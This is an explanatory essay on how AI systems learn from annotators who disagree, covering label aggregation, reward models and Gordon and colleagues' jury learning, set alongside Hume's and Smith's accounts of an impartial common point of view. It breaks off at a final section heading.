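# Simulated Evaluator Panels, Jury Learning and the Search for an Impartial Standpoint

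## How AI systems learn from evaluators who disagree

Many AI systems have to judge things people disagree about, such as whether a comment is abusive or which of two answers is better. Developers train these systems on people's recorded judgments, and usually merge the judgments of each item into one before training. A newer group of methods keeps them separate. A simulated evaluator panel is a set of predictions of how different people, or kinds of people, would judge the same item, together with a rule for combining the predictions into a verdict. Whether this verdict is more impartial than a merged judgment depends partly on why people disagree and how merging affects each kind of disagreement.

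### From five ratings to one label

Suppose someone replies to a stranger online, "You're being ridiculous," and a company pays five people to rate the reply from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). They answer 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4. These ratings are invented, but *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) used a real dataset in which five people rated each of 107,620 social media comments on this scale.

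People who do this work are called annotators, and each judgment they record is called a label. They seldom decide what the labels are for. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that a project manager or a paying client often chooses which values the labelling should favour.

In the usual pipeline, developers next reduce the scale to two categories. Gordon and colleagues counted any rating of 1 or more as toxic, which turns the five ratings into two votes for "not toxic" and three for "toxic". The majority vote, "toxic", becomes the comment's only label, its "ground truth". Developers then train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, on many thousands of comments labeled this way, and test how well it reproduces the majority label on comments it has not seen.

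The stored label is the same as it would be for a reply that all five people rated 4. Moving the cut from 1 to 2 would change the label to "not toxic", by three votes to two. With the cut at 1, annotators in the dataset disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. Gordon and colleagues point out that skipping the vote and training on every separate label does not solve the problem, because a classifier that gives one answer per comment makes the fewest training errors by matching the largest group's label.

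### Reward models, model judges and personas

Chatbots go through a similar process. Annotators compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a reward model, which is a model that predicts human preference, on the results. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. In the widely used Bradley–Terry form, each answer gets a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

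P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. A reward model can therefore represent an even split among annotators with two equal scores.

In practice, reward models make little use of disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one preference dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. One of the reward models trained for the study, a regression model using HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on all the individual labels did not fix this. Training a chatbot on such scores pushes it towards one side of a contested question nearly as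 strongly as towards the agreed answer to an easy one.

Developers can also use a language model as the judge instead of a human. It reads the question and the two answers and picks the better one. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges, too, consistently picked a winner where people had disagreed. This pattern penalised chatbots that refused an unsafe request or asked what a vague one meant, even though some annotators preferred those responses.

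A persona is a description of a person, such as "a retired teacher with conservative views", that a developer puts into a model's prompt so that the model judges as that person would. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that language models' hate-speech labels shift with persona, party and geographical cues. Such a shift is easy to show, but it is much harder to establish whether the new label is the one such a person would choose.

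### Slips, ambiguity and values

Five people might answer 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4 because one of them made a mistake. The annotator who gave the 4 may have been tired or clicked on the wrong end of the scale, and in that case would change the answer on a second look.

Annotators may also disagree because the reply is ambiguous. It could be teasing between friends, but the annotators saw only that line of the conversation. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Whether a post containing the slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Instructions can also be ambiguous, if they ask annotators to identify "toxic" comments without defining the word.

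Or the annotators may have interpreted the reply and the task the same way but still disagree about how much rudeness to a stranger is acceptable. This is a difference in values, in a broad sense that includes taste.

Slips are the only noise that averaging should remove, and it removes them very well. If five annotators hold the same view of a comment and each independently slips with a probability of 0.12, the majority is wrong only about 1.4% of the time, because at least three must slip at once. When an item is ambiguous, extra votes only measure more exactly how people guess at the missing context, and the sensible remedy is to supply that context. When annotators differ in their values, extra votes measure the split more exactly but don't resolve it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a similar finding by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, that disagreement about whether one sentence follows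 from another persisted as more ratings came in.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn these distinctions into a statistical model. The label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* depends on

- μ_j + δ_ij, the shared reading of the item plus this annotator's own stable departure from it;
- β_j, how ambiguous or difficult the item is for everybody;
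- ρ_i, the annotator's standing tendencies, such as a habit of missing sarcasm;
- σ_ijt, whatever went wrong on that occasion.

"You're being ridiculous" is their own example of δ. One annotator calls it offensive both times, another calls it inoffensive both times, and each stands by the judgment afterwards. The slips in the example above are σ. The standing tendency ρ is an error that repeats, so averaging removes it only if different annotators err in different directions.

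Telling the terms apart takes data that most projects never collect. Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs that four annotators labelled, giving written reasons. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). When they instead counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, errors varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Four annotators are very few for estimating the spread between annotators, so the exact values deserve little weight. But the reversal means that the apparent source of error depends on whether one has already assumed a single right answer. Chew and colleagues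 think this assumption may be reasonable for recognising digits or objects, but they doubt that it is for toxicity.

The evidence on how much real disagreement is of each kind is mixed and varies by task. For preference data, Zhang and colleagues' hand analysis traced most of the divergence to factors such as answer length, answer format and underspecified questions. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, attributed under a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. For hate speech, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used a dataset in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified their label. The highlights overlapped about as much between annotators who chose different labels (a mean of 0.586) as between those who chose the same label (0.568), so those who disagreed had evidently not misread the post. But with three annotators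 per post and no information about who they were, the study cannot distinguish cultural differences from personal quirks.

Much of the disagreement in raw labels may come from annotators describing the same comment in different but correct ways, rather than from a clash of values. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators reviewed their conflicting answers about toxic comments and often accepted the other answer as equally correct. Their answers had matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After errors were removed and compatible answers were counted as agreement, the rate was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, though, and usually came from different interpretations of the comment.

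*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends better instructions to address subjectivity as well as ambiguity. Settling value questions in advance this way can produce consistent labels, but then whoever writes the instructions has decided those questions. The labels may also remain inconsistent, and in one hate-speech study, giving annotators a definition did little to improve their agreement.

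### The fall from 0.95 to 0.73

The jury learning paper cites a toxicity classifier whose performance falls from 0.95 to 0.73 ROC AUC when the evaluation counts the labels of dissenting annotators, which a majority vote discards. ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly drawn toxic comment a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.0.

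The figures come from Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, and they describe something a little different from one model scored twice. The study used 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with 4 to 10 annotators for each. Its aim was to score a classifier against every annotator's "primary label", the one that the annotator would give most often if they met the same comment again and again without remembering it. That required an estimate of slips, and the dataset happened to contain 100,696 repeat annotations to base it on. If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability *p*, two answers by the same person to the same comment will differ with probability

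r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p*, the estimated chance that an annotation is a slip, is about 0.176. The researchers then removed the estimated slips. For a comment that 60% of annotators called toxic, this left 54% of annotations as settled toxic opinions and 28% as settled non-toxic ones, with 18% set aside, so about a third of the settled opinions still disagreed with the majority.

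The 0.95 is the best published model's score against majority labels. The 0.73 is the score of a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer, and so would score a perfect 1.0 on an ordinary test. It is the highest score possible for any classifier that must give a single yes or no per comment. An actual model of the period, based on a popular competition design, fell from 0.973 to 0.726, so the shorthand in the jury learning paper gives about the right size for the drop.

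The ceiling depends on how annotators' slips are estimated. It is 0.70 with no correction for slips and 0.81 with another method of estimation, both far below 0.95. After the same adjustment, a model that always predicts the majority label scored 99.7% accuracy on picking the right sense of a word, but 62.6% on judging the credibility of news articles. This difference would be expected if the drop reflects contested questions rather than careless annotators. The result is from 2021, but a stronger model would not raise the ceiling, because the limit comes from the labels.

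### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers have since built ways to train and test models without merging the labels first. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round of a recurring competition, which had two tasks on datasets about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. In the first task, models predict the distribution of labels. For the reply above, the target would be 40% for a rating of 0, 20% each for 1, 2 and 4, and nothing for 3. On rating scales, the organisers score a prediction by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the target. A model that put all the probability on 1 would be off by 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2 points. In the second task, models predict each annotator's answer. Two of the entrants did the first task by predicting each annotator's answer and then counting the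 answers.

Practice lags behind research in this area. Xu and colleagues observe that the major public preference datasets still have either one annotator per item or a single consensus label. However, HelpSteer2, which at first published only mean scores, has since released the individual scores.

Even if a model predicts all five ratings perfectly, someone must still decide whether the reply stays up or comes down. Jury learning lets a practitioner choose whose predicted ratings count, and in what proportion. This makes clear whose judgment prevails, but the chosen group's verdict is not obviously impartial in the sense of David Hume's common point of view, from which people correct for their own position. Averaging can correct slips because each annotator has a settled answer to return to. When the settled answers themselves conflict, there may be no such answer for the average to recover.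 It is therefore unclear whether modelling everyone can give an impartial answer when people disagree about values.

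## What a common point of view is

The Scottish philosopher David Hume faced a similar problem in the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He thought moral judgments come from feelings, which depend on a person's position. People care more about their friends than about strangers, for example. Yet people in very different positions agree about many people's characters, and they keep the same judgments when their own circumstances change. Hume explained this by arguing that they judge from a standpoint anyone can take up. Whether a panel's verdict could count as impartial depends on what this standpoint is and how a person reaches it.

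### Hume's problem

Hume held that a person who judges a character trait to be good feels a distinctive kind of pleasure when considering it. This pleasure comes from sympathy, in a sense close to what people now call empathy. For example, an observer sees a neighbour smiling and forms an idea of the neighbour's happiness, and the idea becomes so lively that it turns into happiness in the observer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume thought that the idea gets its liveliness from the observer's sense of self. Sympathy is therefore strongest for people who resemble the observer or are close in place and time.

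Moral judgments don't vary as sympathy does, so they can't come straight from it. Hume observed that a hard-working servant in one's own house arouses warmer feelings than the Roman senator Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but nobody calls the servant the better man on that account. Another difficulty is that sympathy responds to actual happiness. A generous prisoner in a dungeon benefits nobody, so an observer has no happiness to share, yet people still count the prisoner's generosity as a virtue.

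Hume compared this with sight. Distant objects look small, but people have learned to allow for distance, so they don't say that things shrink as they move away. They also learn to allow for their own position when making moral judgments, because otherwise they would constantly contradict each other and their own earlier judgments. Such conflicts can arise even without selfishness. In *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, Sayre-McCord (1994) points out that two parents can clash simply because each sympathises with their own child.

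### Hume's solution

Suppose a building inspector refuses to pass a new house, and the builder wants to judge her character fairly. He first sets aside his own interest. The delay is costing him money, and Hume would not count a feeling as moral if it depended on that loss.

Next, the builder considers the usual effects of strictness in an inspector, rather than its effects this time. Strict inspectors tend to prevent collapses, though this house might have stood for a century anyway. That tendency makes strictness a virtue even when it happens to do no good, just as generosity remains a virtue in the dungeon.

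Finally, he sympathises with the inspector and with the people who deal with her directly, such as tenants, colleagues and other builders (Hume's term for such people was a person's "narrow circle"). The builder imagines her strictness from each of their positions, and the approval or disapproval he then feels is his moral judgment. Hume wrote that people choose "some common point of view, from which they might survey their object", and he expected this step to bring different judges together. A stranger in another country who took the same step would think about the same tenants and colleagues as the builder, whereas at the start each would have thought about their own friends.

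The circle of people who count depends on the role of the person being judged. Sayre-McCord explains in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment* that a parent's virtues depend mostly on how the parent's character affects the family, and a statesman's on how his character affects a whole country. The circle may exclude other countries. In his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume wrote that when the interests of two countries conflict, people judge a statesman by the good or ill he does his own country and disregard the harm to its enemies.

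Hume's standpoint also sets a standard that people's actual approvals can fail to meet. Sayre-McCord compares it with the standard for colour. A thing is blue if it looks blue to a person with normal sight in normal light, and there is no further test of its true colour. In the same way, a trait is a virtue if it would win approval from the common point of view, even if nobody approves of it now. Unlike the standard for colour, Hume's moral standard must also be one that people can approve of. They might find that they don't, for example if they take up the common point of view, notice a pattern in the approvals it produces, and disapprove of that pattern.

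### What the correction changes

Hume admitted that the method does not always change people's feelings. Sometimes it succeeds only in "correcting our language, where the sentiments are more stubborn and inalterable". For example, the builder may call the inspector a good one but still resent her.

If the builder has only worked out what he would feel in another position, his judgment looks like a product of reasoning, which is awkward for Hume, who derives moral judgments from feeling. The Hume scholar Rachel Cohon answers that a person who imagines the common point of view does feel approval or disapproval from there. The new feeling may merge with the old one or exist beside it, so the builder can approve of the inspector's strictness and resent it at the same time. Cohon thinks he also makes a factual judgment about how much love, hatred, pride or shame the trait will tend to cause, and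 that the common point of view helps keep such judgments true and consistent.

Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, argues that moral feelings do not need correcting. Hume thought that the imagination passes automatically from a familiar cause to its usual effect, so a man hanging safely in an iron cage cannot help picturing his fall. By the same process, Chamberlain argues, anyone who thinks of a generous person, near or far, automatically feels the same moral approval. Only non-moral feelings, such as affection, vary, and people take up the common point of view by leaving these out of what they say. Chamberlain claims this only for the *Enquiry*, and admits that the *Treatise* has passages about correcting moral feelings.

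The dispute matters for panels because a label records what an annotator says. On either reading, a person can have a moral feeling about a comment and a different personal reaction to it. The same annotator might therefore answer "Does this bother you?" and "Is this wrong?" differently, and a model trained on answers to the first question could be bad at predicting answers to the second.

### Smith's spectator and Firth's observer

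Hume's friend Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), based the standard on an imagined judge, the impartial spectator. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, describes how people come to imagine one. They learn to see their own conduct by watching how others react to it, then discover that some of them are misinformed or have something to gain. Because people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they imagine a spectator who knows the facts and has no stake. When their interests conflict with someone else's, they try to look at both "with the eyes of a third person".

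Smith also had a different idea of sympathy from Hume's. Hume's observer picks up the pleasures and pains that other people feel, or would usually feel. Smith's spectator imagines being in their situation, so he can go beyond their reactions and feel something that they don't. Sayre-McCord cites Smith's example of a man who has lost his reason and has no idea how badly off he is. An observer still pities him. Smith thought that people can likewise resent an injustice on behalf of victims who do not resent it themselves.

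In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth described a spectator without human limits, which he called an ideal observer. He proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no interests or passions that favour anyone, and is consistent. Firth accepted that any plausible account of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Others have used different devices for the same purpose, including John Rawls's choosers, who do not know their own place in society, and John Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone.

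### How ideal the standpoint should be

Sayre-McCord (1994) argues that Hume's standpoint is not that of an ideal observer, and should not be. An ideal observer considers the actual effects of someone's character on everybody, which no human can know. Hume's judge needs to know only the usual effects of a kind of character on a limited group. The difference matters because people adopt the standpoint to settle their conflicts. If two people disagree about how an official's conduct affects the world, they will probably disagree in the same way about what an ideal observer would think of it. Sayre-McCord concedes that this does not decide the question, since people who each did their best to estimate the observer's reaction might still agree well enough.

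An accessible standard disadvantages people outside the circle. Sayre-McCord grants that anyone who values pleasure no matter whose it is will want a wider standard, but he thinks they must then explain why people should care about those with whom they have no sympathy.

There are also difficulties inside the circle, and Ben-Moshe collects several from other scholars in *Hume's General Point of View*. The inspector may be polite to her colleagues and rude to builders, so that each group knows only part of her character. The people in her circle may be biased. An observer who sympathises with the circle will still sympathise more with members who are like the observer. According to *Catharine Macaulay on Cultivating our Sympathetic Potential* (2025), the eighteenth-century historian made a related complaint. She argued that Hume's sympathies had coloured his own *History of England*, and that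 his general point of view therefore could not do what he claimed.

Ben-Moshe proposes a repair in two stages. Each judge first sympathises with at least some of the people in at least some of the person's circles. The judges then compare their reactions and reason together, aiming for the verdict they would reach with complete and unbiased knowledge of all the circles. He bases this partly on Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), which makes the "joint verdict" of good critics the standard for works of art. These critics resemble a panel more closely than anything in the *Treatise* does. But Hume counted their verdicts only if they were practised and free of prejudice, and Ben-Moshe's judges can all agree and still be wrong if they have not come close enough to the ideal conditions.

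In his paper on Smith, Ben-Moshe calls this kind of theory a "modest" ideal observer theory. The standard is hypothetical, like Firth's, but people can construct it from their own experience. He distinguishes a society's own impartial spectator, who applies its norms fairly, from a universal one, who can judge the norms themselves. A person can move from the first to the second by learning more about a group that their society disregards, imagining being in that group's situation, and eventually imagining being one of its members. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton drew on his own experience to correct false beliefs about Africans and described the voyage as it must have seemed to the captives.

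Explaining morality by an impartial judge may look circular, because impartiality is already a moral idea. Ben-Moshe accepts that his account assumes some commitment to impartiality, but says that this commitment leaves open whom it covers. Even slaveholders, he argues, expected fair treatment from one another. His argument for extending impartiality to everybody relies on psychology, and he does not claim that everyone will extend it that far. A slaveholder who refused to imagine being a slave would lack something important, but would not obviously be contradicting himself.

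### A town that agrees

Impartiality is different from the average opinion, a representative sample, neutrality between all views, and agreement, though people easily confuse it with them. A case in which a whole community shares a prejudice shows the difference.

Suppose every resident of a town falsely believes that travelling harvest workers are thieves. An innkeeper there writes online, "No rooms for travellers. Let them sleep with the animals." A company asks the residents to rate the comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and they all answer 0.

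The average opinion is 0 whether the company asks ten residents or ten thousand, because averaging can only reduce the effect of differences between residents, and these residents do not differ.

A representative sample of the town would reproduce its prejudice. The company could count the travellers as part of the population, which is a step towards what the economist Amartya Sen calls open impartiality. But if travellers make up 5% of the new population and all answer 4, the mean rises only to 0.2 and the majority still answers 0, because the sample weights each view by how many people hold it. Smith's spectator considers whether a traveller's cold night matters less than a resident's would, and the answer does not depend on the number of travellers.

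Neutrality between all views would not help the travellers either. Within the town there is only one view, so there is nothing to be neutral between. If the company adds the travellers' view and treats the two as equally good, it still needs some other basis for deciding whether the comment stays up. An impartial judge gives people equal consideration, and may on that basis firmly reject what some of them think. Ben-Moshe discusses a similar danger for Smith's theory, that someone who steps back from every local standard may have nothing left to judge by. His universal spectator avoids this by leaving most local standards in place and requiring them to take account of everyone's interests and points of view.

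People can agree without taking a common point of view, because they may share a mistake. Hume hoped that a common point of view would lead people to agree, which is probably why the two are easy to confuse. Disagreement does not prove that someone is partial, either. In his essay on taste, Hume accepted that some differences would remain even among good critics.

Hume's method gives an uncertain result here. Setting aside self-interest changes nothing for a resident who owns no inn. Considering the usual effects of turning travellers away helps only if the resident stops believing that they steal. The result then depends on who belongs to the innkeeper's circle. The travellers deal with him directly, so a resident who followed the method fully would have to imagine being turned away. But the resident might instead compare the innkeeper to Hume's statesman and judge him by the good he does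 his own town. On Ben-Moshe's universal reading, Smith's spectator must also consider the travellers, because "all concerned" means everyone the act affects. The argument for panels needs a common point of view that includes people outside the community that is judging, because a narrower one would not reliably condemn the comment.

### The argument for panels

Hume and Smith both describe a way for one evaluator to correct their own judgment. A panel leaves each evaluator's judgment as it is and combines it with the others. The claim that this, too, leads to an impartial verdict rests on four premises:

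1. Fidelity: each simulated evaluator judges as the person or group it stands for would.
2. Coverage: the panel holds every standpoint that matters, in weights that its designers could justify to all.
3. Cancellation: the evaluators' partialities differ enough that combining their verdicts removes them.
4. Authority: what remains after combination is what people would approve from a common point of view.

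If all four hold, the panel's verdict is what people would approve from a common point of view. The first three alone show only that the panel reports the opinion of a well-chosen group whose members' partialities balance out.

Fidelity requires the model's predictions to match people's real answers to comments it has not seen. They must match for each kind of person, since a panel could predict the residents perfectly and the travellers badly and still score well on average. When an evaluator stands for a group whose members disagree, someone has to decide which of their answers counts as the group's. The designers must also decide whether to predict people's first reactions or their considered judgments.

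Coverage requires a reason for who is on the panel and how much they count. The travellers clearly belong on a panel that judges comments about travellers, but their weight is harder to settle. Weighting by population gives them 5% of the weight and the panel a mean rating of 0.2, while weighting the two groups equally gives a mean of 2. The designers would need a reason for their choice that both residents and travellers could accept.

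A little algebra shows what cancellation demands. Suppose that a comment has an impartial rating *v*, and that evaluator *i* gives it the rating *v* + *b*_i, where *b*_i is the effect of that evaluator's partiality. If each evaluator has a weight *w*_i and the weights add up to 1, the panel's mean rating is

*v* + Σ *w*_i *b*_i.

The mean equals *v* only if the weighted partialities add up to zero, so even a varied group of evaluators can give a biased mean. If the impartial rating of the innkeeper's comment is 4, each resident has a partiality of −4. The travellers' rating of 4 is already correct, so including them dilutes the residents' error without cancelling it. Cancelling it would require some evaluators to rate the comment above 4, which is impossible because the scale ends there.

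The algebra also works only if there is an impartial rating *v*, and the authority premise has to justify that assumption. If half of a panel answers 0 and half answers 4, the mean is 2, a rating nobody gave. It might be the impartial answer or merely the midpoint between two opposed views. Sayre-McCord's discussion of Smith suggests a way to tell which. He argues that people should ask whether an impartial spectator would approve of their relying on the spectator's reactions as a standard. For a panel, the question is whether someone who considered the interests of everyone affected would approve of letting its verdict decide.

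What a common point of view is may depend on where it gets its authority, and Hume's readers disagree about this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* lists several proposals. Sayre-McCord proposes that the common point of view allows people to avoid practical conflicts, and Cohon proposes that it is the standpoint most likely to give them true moral beliefs. Jacqueline Taylor thinks its authority comes from social deliberation among people with good judgment. A panel's verdict could plausibly settle a conflict if the parties agreed to accept it. It would be harder to say that the panel deliberates if a program merely combines the evaluators' verdicts, because they never hear each other's reasons.

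## Jury learning: modelling each annotator and choosing the jury

In jury learning, a practitioner specifies what kinds of people should judge a comment, and a program predicts how annotators of those kinds would rate it. Gordon and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and the simulated panel in its present form began with their paper. Other researchers had already modelled individual annotators, and in the 2019 project WeBuildAI, stakeholders designed models of their own beliefs and a program gave each model one vote. Jury learning lets a practitioner assemble a panel from the annotators of an existing dataset and change its members without collecting new labels.

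### Predicting one person's rating

The method needs a dataset that keeps each annotator's labels separate and records some facts about each annotator. The toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used had 17,280 annotators, each of whom rated at least 20 of its 107,620 comments. Annotators also reported their gender, race, education, political affiliation and age, whether they were parents, and whether religion was important to them.

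Suppose one of these annotators never saw the reply "You're being ridiculous". To predict her rating, the model uses three lists of numbers, called embeddings. The first represents the comment and comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets. BERTweet gives similar lists to comments with similar content. The second represents the annotator. It starts random, and training adjusts it until it reflects how she tends to rate. The third represents the groups she belongs to. The model learns it from the ratings of everyone in those groups, which helps when she has rated only a few comments.

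The model joins these lists and passes them through a deep and cross network, a design originally made to recommend products and films to web users. The "cross" part multiplies each number by a weighted sum of the others, so the prediction can depend on combinations of numbers. For example, a joke about religion may offend one annotator and amuse another. A model that only added an effect for the joke to an effect for the annotator could not represent this. The "deep" part is an ordinary neural network that picks up less regular patterns. The output is a single number, the predicted rating.

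Nobody has rated a new comment, so the model must judge it from its text alone, whereas a film recommender can also use other viewers' ratings of the film. Gordon and colleagues therefore trained the language model and the recommender together for two passes through the data. They then froze the language model, because models of its type soon start to memorise their training examples, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

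Training minimised the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, which pulls uncertain predictions towards the middle. If an annotator is equally likely to give a comment 0 or 4, the best prediction by this measure is 2, a rating she would never give. Simulated evaluators will therefore tend to give more moderate ratings than the people they represent.

### Drawing 100 juries

The practitioner fills 12 seats, the usual number on an American jury. A seat can go to a particular annotator or to anyone who fits a description, such as "Black" or "Black LGBTQ+ woman". The program randomly draws annotators who fit the seats and takes the mean of their predicted ratings. In the published tests, it did this 100 times and took the median of the 100 means as the verdict.

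This "median of means" limits the effect of bad predictions. Suppose there were only five juries, with means of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.5, and the model's predictions were badly wrong for several annotators on the last one. The average of the five means is 1.3, but the median is 1.1, and would still be 1.1 if the last jury's mean were 4. Gordon and colleagues note that the median helps much less when the model is wrong about most of the annotators.

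Repeated draws also show how much the verdict depends on which annotators are selected. The program might report, for example, that 85% of juries found the comment toxic. This is one reason to model individual annotators, since a single predicted rating for "Black women" would hide disagreements among Black women.

Those disagreements have little effect on the verdict, however. Over many draws, the median jury mean is usually close to the average of the groups' mean ratings, weighted by the number of seats each group has. A group whose members all answer 1 would contribute about the same as a group split evenly between 0 and 2, though the split group would make the jury means vary more.

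### Changing who sits

If group *k* has *p*_k of the 12 seats and its mean predicted rating is *s*_k, the jury's rating is

*v* = Σ *p*_k *s*_k / 12,

and the comment counts as toxic if *v* is above 1. Suppose that group A's mean prediction for a comment is 0.8 and group B's is 1.4. A jury with nine members from A and three from B gives 0.95, so the comment is not toxic. With seven from A and five from B, the rating is 1.05 and the comment is toxic. Two changed seats have reversed the verdict.

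Gordon and colleagues' program can search for such a change automatically. It finds what they call a counterfactual jury, the composition closest to the current one that would have decided the other way. To do this, it chooses new seat numbers *p*\*_k that minimise

Σ (*p*_k − *p*\*_k)²,

while keeping 12 seats in total, giving no group a negative number and moving *v* to the other side of the threshold. In the example, moving two seats from A to B scores 2² + 2² = 8, and moving three scores 18, so the program moves two. Moving one would give exactly 1.00, which is not above the threshold. (In the paper's study of moderators, exactly 1 does count as toxic, and one seat would have been enough.)

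The formula squares the changes, so it penalizes a large change to one group more than small changes to several. Moving three seats between six different groups scores only 6, so the "closest" jury doesn't always have the fewest new members.

When a platform removes someone's post, it could use a counterfactual jury to show them how close the decision was and whose ratings decided it. But a close decision may also depend on which annotators are drawn for the jury. If predicted ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the mean rating of a 12-person jury has a standard deviation of about 0.29. Roughly 43% of juries with seven members from A and five from B would then still find the comment non-toxic.

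The jury's composition can also vary with the comment, which Gordon and colleagues call a conditional jury. In their sample code, six seats stay the same for every tweet. The other six go to women if the tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black annotators if it contains "#blm". A program that sorts comments by topic could assign these six seats while relying less on hashtags.

A conditional jury could seat travellers to judge the innkeeper's comment about them, much as Hume's judge considers the people in a person's circle. But each traveller would judge from their own position. Whether a group should get extra seats because a comment targets it is a separate question about coverage.

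### How accurate the predictions are

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments that were not in its training data. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual rating on the scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for every annotator, had an error of 0.90. A version of jury learning that was given the annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81. The full model's error was 0.61, so most of the improvement came from modelling individual annotators.

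The full model's accuracy also varied less between groups. The standard classifier's error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, whereas the full model's errors were 0.62 and 0.65. This is good evidence for fidelity, which has to hold for each kind of person.

To test whole juries, the researchers took 550 comments that ten annotators had rated and treated those ten as the jury. The mean predicted rating differed from the mean actual rating by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. With only ten people, the mean depends a good deal on who they are, which the standard classifier cannot take into account.

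Errors are smaller for juries than for individuals because individual errors partly cancel. If the errors for different annotators were unrelated, the jury error should be about 0.19 (0.61 divided by the square root of 10). The actual figure of 0.27 suggests that the model tends to misjudge some comments in the same direction for several annotators, though these comments may also have been harder than average.

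An error of 0.27 is large compared with the difference of 0.10 between the two juries in the example. The group means in a counterfactual search average over more people, so their random error should be smaller. Averaging would not remove any error that the predictions share, and for comments near the threshold that error could matter more than a change of two seats.

### What moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 people who moderate online communities, mostly on the chat platform Discord, to compose juries for an imaginary social media platform. Each moderator saw a sample of comments and filled 12 seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries and left out two because the moderators who composed them had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

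The annotators behind each label in the dataset were, on average, 74% White. By comparison, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the representation of non-White people, or about nine seats in 12, and 31.5 times the representation of non-binary people. Thirteen of the moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten said they prioritised groups targeted in the sample comments. The form may have influenced the result, because it offered seven options for race, and a moderator who spread the seats evenly across them would have produced a mostly non-White jury.

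On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about the reversed comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. Gordon and colleagues conclude that jury learning has its biggest effect on the most divisive comments.

The comparison behind the 13.6% figure changed both the jury's composition and the prediction model, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the moderators' choices. Even a jury with the dataset's original make-up would probably have disagreed with the standard classifier about some comments. Many of those comments would have been close to the threshold, where one would expect annotators to disagree most. Running two compositions through the same model would show more clearly how much the composition matters.

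### Explicit choice without impartiality

Gordon and colleagues argue that as long as people disagree about what counts as harassment, every classifier must represent some of them more than others. They are sceptical of dataset builders who aim for impartiality, and do not claim it for their own juries. Jury learning requires the practitioner to choose openly whom the classifier represents. Gordon and colleagues call this a form of procedural justice, meaning that they defend the process. They do not guarantee fair outcomes, since a practitioner who seats racist annotators, deliberately or by accident, will get a racist classifier.

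They also say that the comparison with legal juries is loose. In an American court, the two sides argue over who will sit, and the jurors then deliberate. In jury learning, one practitioner can choose the whole jury, and there is no deliberation, so an annotator's predicted rating stays the same even if a good argument would have changed their mind.

Jury learning is limited by its dataset. If annotators' labels misrepresent their views, the predictions will too, and practitioners can choose jurors only from the annotators who took part. Even with more than 17,000 annotators, the researchers had to drop an average of 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions because too few annotators had the requested combination of characteristics. Collecting more personal information would help, but characteristics such as sexual orientation are private, and an attacker might recover them from the data.

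Platforms could also use juries to avoid responsibility. A company could blame an unpopular decision on the jury, even though the company chose the jurors, the comments they judged and the weight given to their verdict. Gordon and colleagues hold that the company remains accountable. They recommend that it publish the jury's composition and let outsiders try different ones. Stakeholders could then object to the exclusion of a group, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side removes a juror on improper grounds.

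### What later models learned about annotators

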